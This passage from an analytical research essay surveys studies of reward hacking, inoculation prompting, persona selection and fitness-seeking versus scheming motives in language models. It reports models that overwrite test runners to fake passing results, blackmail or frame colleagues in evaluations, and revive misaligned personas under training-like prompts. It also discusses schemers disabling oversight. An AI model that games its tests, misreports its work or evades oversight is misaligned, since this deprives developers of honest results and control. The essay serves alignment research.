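If inoculation prompts work by making the training examples less surprising, a prompt that produces more of the bad behaviour before training should also protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of five cases. The fifth was Qwen-2-7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but they still worked as inoculation. Reduced surprise therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least if we measure surprise by how often the model cheats before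 training.

### When the training prompt returns

In the example, cheating under A still becomes more likely after inoculated training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real models, even when the prompt differed from the one used in training. The paper first looked at a more ordinary precaution, mixing bad training data with good data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string.

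In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of harmless recipes and recipes for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. Every question, in both training and testing, included a distinctive formatting instruction. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten trained models gave Hitler as their name at most 1% of the time, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

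These models were trained on fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model usually trains on its own recent outputs. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. The trained model then gave no misaligned answers to their general questions under prompts that were similar in form to the inoculation prompt or opposite in meaning. Under the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with inoculation may therefore leave a smaller problem than the Hitler experiment suggests, but it probably doesn't eliminate the problem.

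Two other papers help explain which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the network's internal activity under different prompts just before it responds. Prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce a state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts alone. That fits the idea that the effects of training spread furthest to prompts the network processes similarly to the training prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the bad training data. Prompts containing the token often brought back misaligned behaviour even when they negated it, although the strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

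A good safety test result under an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under prompts that resemble its training data. The system prompt is usually part of the harness, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model could accidentally bring back the behaviour. The model's developer knows what the training prompts looked like and can test similar ones, but the company usually can't.

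### One set of weights with conflicting policies

A reward under one prompt can change behaviour under many others. This is good evidence that the weights are what training alters, but it is harder to conclude that the weights are a single agent. Tan and colleagues trained one network to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits sixteen separate sets of preferences over the same 500 tasks to one model, Gemma-3-27B, fifteen for personas described in prompts and one for the default assistant. If these preferences conflict, we can't say what the weights as a whole prefer without choosing a prompt, just as we couldn't say which side the shared weights wanted to win in Werewolves.

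One reply is that people also behave differently in different settings. A spy who is friendly at the office and copies documents at night is still one agent with one plan. A model that behaves well under ordinary prompts and badly under special ones could also be one agent with one plan.

The spy's two behaviours serve the same goal, but it is hard to think of a goal that requires giving misaligned answers when they have to be Python strings, or claiming to be Hitler after an instruction not to adopt unexpected characters. The same prompt also had very different effects on models that differed only in their random seeds. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. These behaviours look more like accidental associations from training than one agent's strategy. Another model could still have a plan that it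 follows under every prompt, but researchers would need evidence of that plan beyond the shared weights.

### Cheating that did not spread

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had less success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used openly available models of up to 120 billion parameters. The models regularly learned to cheat on programming problems, but misalignment appeared mainly in two tests. One of their worst models framed a human colleague in 65% of attempts but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5% of the time.

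Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from inoculation. The highest rates on the blackmail and framing tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what Jose and Stastny found. This is weak evidence against the technique, because it comes from one run per prompt on a small model, with a training setting that seems to reduce misalignment anyway. They also replaced Anthropic's graders, which sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment when applied to smaller models. Differences in grading could explain part of the disagreement about how common misalignment is.

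Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat in training led to almost no other misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in a wide range of coding environments that required different tricks, without telling the models about the tricks first. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The trained models also cheated more in new environments, including a chess task. But their misalignment scores on Anthropic's six tests were about zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test, as it had before training.

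Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling the model that cheating was terrible and evil, while still rewarding it for cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, and the misalignment scores hardly changed. Supervised training on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they aren't immune to misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them, not a general disposition. A model disposed to seek reward above all should have improved wherever it could game the score. In a maze task, the trained model could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. It did exploit the function the few times it looked, but it often didn't look. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more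 general drive. A commenter on their post asks whether they tested for misalignment under prompts like those used in training, where Dubiński and colleagues would expect to find it.

### A character that the network can play

In *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest why the effects of such training sometimes spread so widely. During pretraining, a network learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, which requires some model of what each of them wants and believes. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. To predict the effect of training on a particular response to a prompt, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way. They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character.

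This resembles updating a belief on evidence. Suppose the network starts with a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would cheat unasked half the time, and a decent one 1% of the time. One unasked cheat changes the odds of malice from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a 34% chance. If the prompt had asked for cheating, and both characters were equally likely to comply, the chance would stay at 1%. The numbers are invented and gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows why inoculation should work if the account is right.

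*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. This suggests that later training adjusts existing characters more than it builds new ones.

If the account is right, beliefs and goals belong to the character and not to the weights. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model that has only been pretrained continues a story in which Linda wants a recommendation from David, who secretly wants the same job. The same weights produce both characters, so there is no reason to attribute either character's goals to the weights. Conflicting policies in one model would then be no more puzzling than opposing characters in one novel. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that their models learn "conditional personas".

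However, Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a problem for this account. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to approve of reward hacking, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. If the Assistant sincerely held this view, cheating should have been weak evidence of malice. But after the same reinforcement learning, the model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The documents alone had already made the model much more likely to fail the blackmail test, but with that test excluded, cheating still raised its score by 0.134, about four times the rise in the original model.

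A defender could say that the documents changed what the Assistant says about cheating without changing what the network associates with it. Jose and Stastny suggest something like this, and a second experiment supports it. They trained the model on documents claiming that AI systems that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't seem to have. After the model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences in its moral reasoning significantly more often. So documents can create a new association more easily than remove an old one. But this also means a developer can't learn which character training will select by asking the Assistant for its views.

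Yudelson and Ivanov's results are at least as hard to explain. The model's behaviour in other settings barely changed, even though it kept cheating after an instruction never to do so and announced that it was cheating, which seems like strong evidence of a bad character. One commenter suggests that recent training data may contain many coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so the network can adopt a less sinister character. Another suggests that some models play a more consistent character across settings than others. Both ideas are plausible, but if the account can explain wide, narrow or no spread after the fact, it needs to predict which will occur. For now it seems more useful for choosing training prompts than for predicting how far a particular behaviour will spread.

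Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's agency comes from the Assistant character. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. The experiments on inoculation don't distinguish these views well, because a network with its own goals could also learn to play different characters under different prompts. More direct evidence for the second view would be a pattern of choices that served the same end under many characters, including characters with no reason to want it.

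## Patterns of computation inside the weights as the thing selected

Training might strengthen or weaken a character inside a network, such as the Assistant. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a more general proposal. In their behavioral selection model, training selects cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. On this view, the weights are too large a unit because they contain many patterns that compete to control what the model does. The policy is the result of that competition, and the system includes a harness and tools that ordinary training doesn't change.

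### From grabbing trash to influence in deployment

Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can. One cognitive pattern in its network might be to reach for an object when the camera shows trash in the middle of the picture. The pattern makes the arm grab a bottle, the bottle ends up in the can, and the trainer gives a reward. The update then strengthens the computations that led to the grab, including this pattern, so the pattern controls more of the robot's behaviour on the next attempt. If the robot does well, the developer deploys it, and the pattern still guides the arm.

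Mallen and Shlegeris call this last outcome "influence through deployment", meaning that the pattern helps determine what the model does when people use it. They draw the steps as a causal graph, with arrows from a pattern's actions to their consequences, including the pattern's own later influence. They use the graph to predict that the patterns most likely to drive behaviour in deployment are those whose actions during training do most to bring about that influence.

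The trash robot comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which Turner argued against the common assumption that a capable reinforcement learner will try to maximize its reward. In his version, a human gives the reward by pressing a button. The robot may come to understand what the button does, but training has only reinforced its computations about trash, so it has no particular motive to press the button itself. It might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect trash.

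Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that mainly want to pass on their genes. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

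Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, but the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The argument is also weaker for language models. The robot has to learn about trash before it can have thoughts about reward, but a pretrained language model has already read about reward, so training can reinforce such thoughts from the start. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model that mainly pursues its reward signal.

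### Three kinds of motive behind the same cheating

Suppose the coding agent edits the tests whenever it can get away with it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motivation that could produce this behaviour.

The first is fitness-seeking, in which a pattern aims at being selected or at a close cause of selection, such as reward. The agent edits the tests because that raises its score. The second is scheming, in which a pattern aims at some distant goal, such as having power in ten years. The agent edits the tests because a model with low scores would be retrained or replaced before it could pursue that goal. The third is a kludge, a collection of narrower drives that happen to work well together in training. One drive might be to change the expected output when a test keeps failing, without any thought of reward.

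All three can be equally successful in training, so the reward doesn't favor one over another, but they could behave very differently later. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to raise its score, and a schemer might try to disable oversight once it had a good chance of succeeding. A kludge is less likely to carry out a competent plan in situations unlike its training. Yudelson and Ivanov's model, which often failed to look for the reward function in the maze, seems more like a kludge than a reward-seeker.

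Redwood Research gives some reasons to expect fitness-seeking. Training reinforces a single goal that applies to every task more often than a narrow trick that works only on some. A schemer has a single goal too, but it must also reason that reward is worth seeking only as long as it serves that distant goal. If that qualification never makes a difference in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. These reasons are plausible, but they concern what networks learn easily rather than which motive earns more reward.

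### Actions, episodes and deployment

The predicted motive depends on what exactly gets reinforced. In basic policy-gradient training, an action at time t is reinforced in proportion to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. If the only reward is 1 at the end of the attempt and γ is 1, every action has a return of 1. A pattern that aims at the return on its own action then behaves exactly like one that aims at the reward for the whole episode.

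A pattern that aims only at passing the tests and one that aims at the return on its own action can choose differently when the developer also scores individual actions. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, and a human reviewer adds a score for how sensible each command looks. Command A looks good and gets 0.3 from the reviewer, but leaves a 50% chance that the tests will pass. Command B gets 0 from the reviewer and leaves a 70% chance. The expected return is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The first pattern chooses B, while the second chooses A and is reinforced more, so training favours the second pattern in this set-up.

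Redwood Research thinks such a pattern might be safer, because a single action is not enough to take over the world. In deployment, the developer could set the reviewer's scores to zero, so that every action is again aimed at the final result. But the patterns behind separate actions might still work together against the developer.

The best strategy for a pattern that aims at reward on the episode depends on how long the episode is. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which is close to Carlsmith's incentivized episode. By this definition, one conversation can contain two episodes. If a developer asks the model to confess any cheating and rewards the confession separately, such a pattern may do best by cheating and then confessing. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research similarly expects one reward-seeking instance to report another's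 misbehaviour if reporting is rewarded. Two instances with the same weights and the same kind of motive would then have conflicting aims, which is a problem for anyone who counts agents by their weights or by their goals.

The third possibility is a pattern that aims at influence in deployment, even if this means giving up reward. Developers could create one by accident while trying to remove reward-seekers. Suppose they honestly offer a model full control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A pattern that aims only at current reward should accept, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy the model, while one that aims at influence in deployment should decline. If the developers discard every model that accepts and try again, they may end up with a model that declines in order to gain influence in deployment, or with a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer.

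This is an outer loop like those in the daily prisoner's dilemma, and it can reverse what the gradient updates favour. Limits inside the update can have a similar effect. PPO restricts how much one update can change an action's probability, so beyond a certain point a higher return brings no more reinforcement. Suppose, as a simplification, that returns above 1 count as 1. A gamble with a 20% chance of a return of 10 has an expected return of 2, but it gets only 0.2 units of reinforcement on average, while a safe action with a return of 1 gets 1 unit. A pattern that maximized expected return would take the gamble and lose influence to one that chose the safe action.

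Redwood Research treats all these motives as idealized cases and expects real models to have a mixture of them. The argument is useful mainly because it shows that "trained to get reward" is too vague to predict which motives a model will have.

### When reasoning about reward takes over

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to ask when training should favour reasoning about reward over skills that earn reward without it. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two types, according to whether the model reasons about getting reward. The expected reward is then

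p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability that an attempt involves such reasoning, s is the average reward when it does, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the "local skill", because it consists of habits that work in one training environment and may not help in others.

Training can raise all three quantities. If s and l are success rates and we measure each quantity in log-odds, the gradient pulls on them are:

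- on p: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- on s: p · s(1 − s)
- on l: (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The first pull is positive as long as reasoning about reward works better than the local skill. The other two show that the model gets better at whichever approach it already uses more.

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts (p) and succeeds in 60% of those (s) and 30% of the rest (l). Training's pull is then about 0.003 on p, 0.002 on s and 0.208 on l. The local skill, measured by l, improves fast enough to overtake reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common.

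Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and what the model learns about reward-seeking in one carries over fully to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. The first two pulls become about 0.30 and 0.24, and the pull on each local skill stays at 0.208. Reward-seeking now takes over before the local skills can catch up.

The post's main hypothesis, based on its calculations, is that training on more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held in simulations where environments differed and skills carried over more easily between similar ones. Reward-seeking can become dominant even in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough.

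These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulations assume that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. They also assume that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help at all when the model does think about reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since a coding agent that aims to pass its tests still has to know how to fix bugs. The post suggests that including this connection would make reward-seeking become dominant more easily, because it could draw on every local skill. A commenter argues instead that if reward-seeking merely makes use of local skills, training shouldn't favour it, because the extra reasoning uses compute and may bring no benefit.

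The post proposes small experiments to settle such questions. Researchers would set up training so that reasoning about reward gives a language model a measurable advantage, train it in one or more environments, and check whether the reasoning spreads as the equations predict. Until someone has done this, the mathematical model is a good source of hypotheses but doesn't show whether today's training produces reward-seekers.

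### How much selection can explain

In the same equations, if two patterns earn the same reward, s − l is zero and training doesn't directly push p toward either one. The outcome then depends on how common each pattern was at the start and how easily it improves. This limits the whole approach, because reward-seeking, scheming and a good kludge are supposed to earn the same reward, so we can't predict from selection alone which of them a developer will get.

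Redwood Research accepts this and attributes the choice to "implicit priors", meaning whatever makes a network more likely to learn one motive than another that is equally fit. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a related point about what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Pretraining may matter more than the reward if it mostly determines those strategies. The experiments with inoculation prompts fit this view, since the same reward had different effects under different prompts.

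A defender can reply that selection still rules out many patterns. A pattern that regularly lowers reward for no later gain should lose influence, even if it was easy to learn. But this prediction is modest, because the patterns that remain include both harmless habits and plans to seize power.

Mallen has since said that the model leaves out some important causes of motivation, including what AI systems conclude when they reflect on their own goals. He compares this to human culture, which explains many desires that natural selection doesn't. Redwood Research describes how a goal could spread without any gradient update if one instance starts to pursue something ambitious, perhaps by chance, and others pick up the goal from a shared memory. It cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X as an example of a trait that spread in roughly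 this way. A developer who tested the weights before deployment could miss such a goal completely.

It is also hard to say what counts as one pattern. The trash-grabbing pattern could equally be described as two, one that recognizes trash and one that moves the arm, and the first might also serve a pattern that avoids trash. Nothing in a network marks off one pattern from another, and the same weights take part in many of them. *Physics of RL* avoids the problem by sorting whole attempts according to the reasoning in them, but the phrase "to get a high reward" in a model's reasoning may just mean "to do this well".

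A commenter on *Physics of RL* adds that even "reward-seeking" combines two properties: whether the system plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it could change or as a fixed part of the situation. A system could have either property without the other. If researchers can't agree on whether two attempts show the same pattern, they can't measure whether training has made it more common. Weights and harnesses have a practical advantage because a developer can save, count and compare them.

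### What gets copied and what acts

Even if researchers solved these problems and confirmed that training selects cognitive patterns, this wouldn't show that a pattern is an agent, because the thing a process selects need not be the thing that acts.

Biologists and philosophers have long debated a similar question about evolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates with a herd of deer. Faster deer escape more predators and leave more offspring, so the herd becomes faster over the generations. Richard Dawkins called the genes that make deer fast "replicators" and the deer that carry them "vehicles". David Hull later defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure directly. He replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", meaning something, such as a deer, that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that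 affects which replicators get copied.

If the weights correspond to the genes, then the system while it attempts a task is a better counterpart of the deer than the trajectory is, because the attempt succeeds or fails as a whole. The trajectory is more like the deer's life story, since it is a record of what happened.

Weights are most like genes in population-based training, which copies the weights. GRPO instead changes the one set of weights that produced all four attempts to fix a bug. This is as if four deer with identical genes had different luck, and someone then edited the next generation's genes based on what happened to them.

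That resembles learning within one animal's life more than evolution. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to cover both of these and the immune system. In their account, selection requires variation, and replication has to alternate with interaction that determines which changes get passed on. When an animal learns from the results of its behaviour, the interaction mostly includes parts of the outside world, and the lasting changes are in its nervous system. This fits a trained network fairly well, with the weights in place of the nervous system. But Hull and colleagues admit that an account general enough for all three cases is hard to make without emptying it of content.

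Baum sets a looser standard in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*. Selection requires only that some variants recur more often than others because of their effects, and copying is just one way to recur. A cognitive pattern easily meets this standard. The trash-grabbing computation, for example, recurs whenever the robot sees trash, and training makes it recur more reliably. A goal that one instance writes into a shared memory and others adopt comes closer to being copied in Hull's sense, although the copy is in text, not in the weights.

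Whichever standard we use, the pattern is a poor candidate for the interactor. It can't grab a bottle without a camera, an arm and the rest of the network, just as a gene for speed can't outrun a wolf without a body. The difference between what training selects and what acts is even larger for Kimi K2.5, whose frozen sub-agents could carry out most of the searches.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd distinguishes two further questions about the "unit of selection": which entity shows the adaptation that selection produces, and which entity benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that biologists often create confusion by treating an answer to one of the four questions as an answer to the others. The answers can differ in AI training. In WHALE, how well the harness suits the model is a feature of the pair, although no training step copies the pair as a unit.
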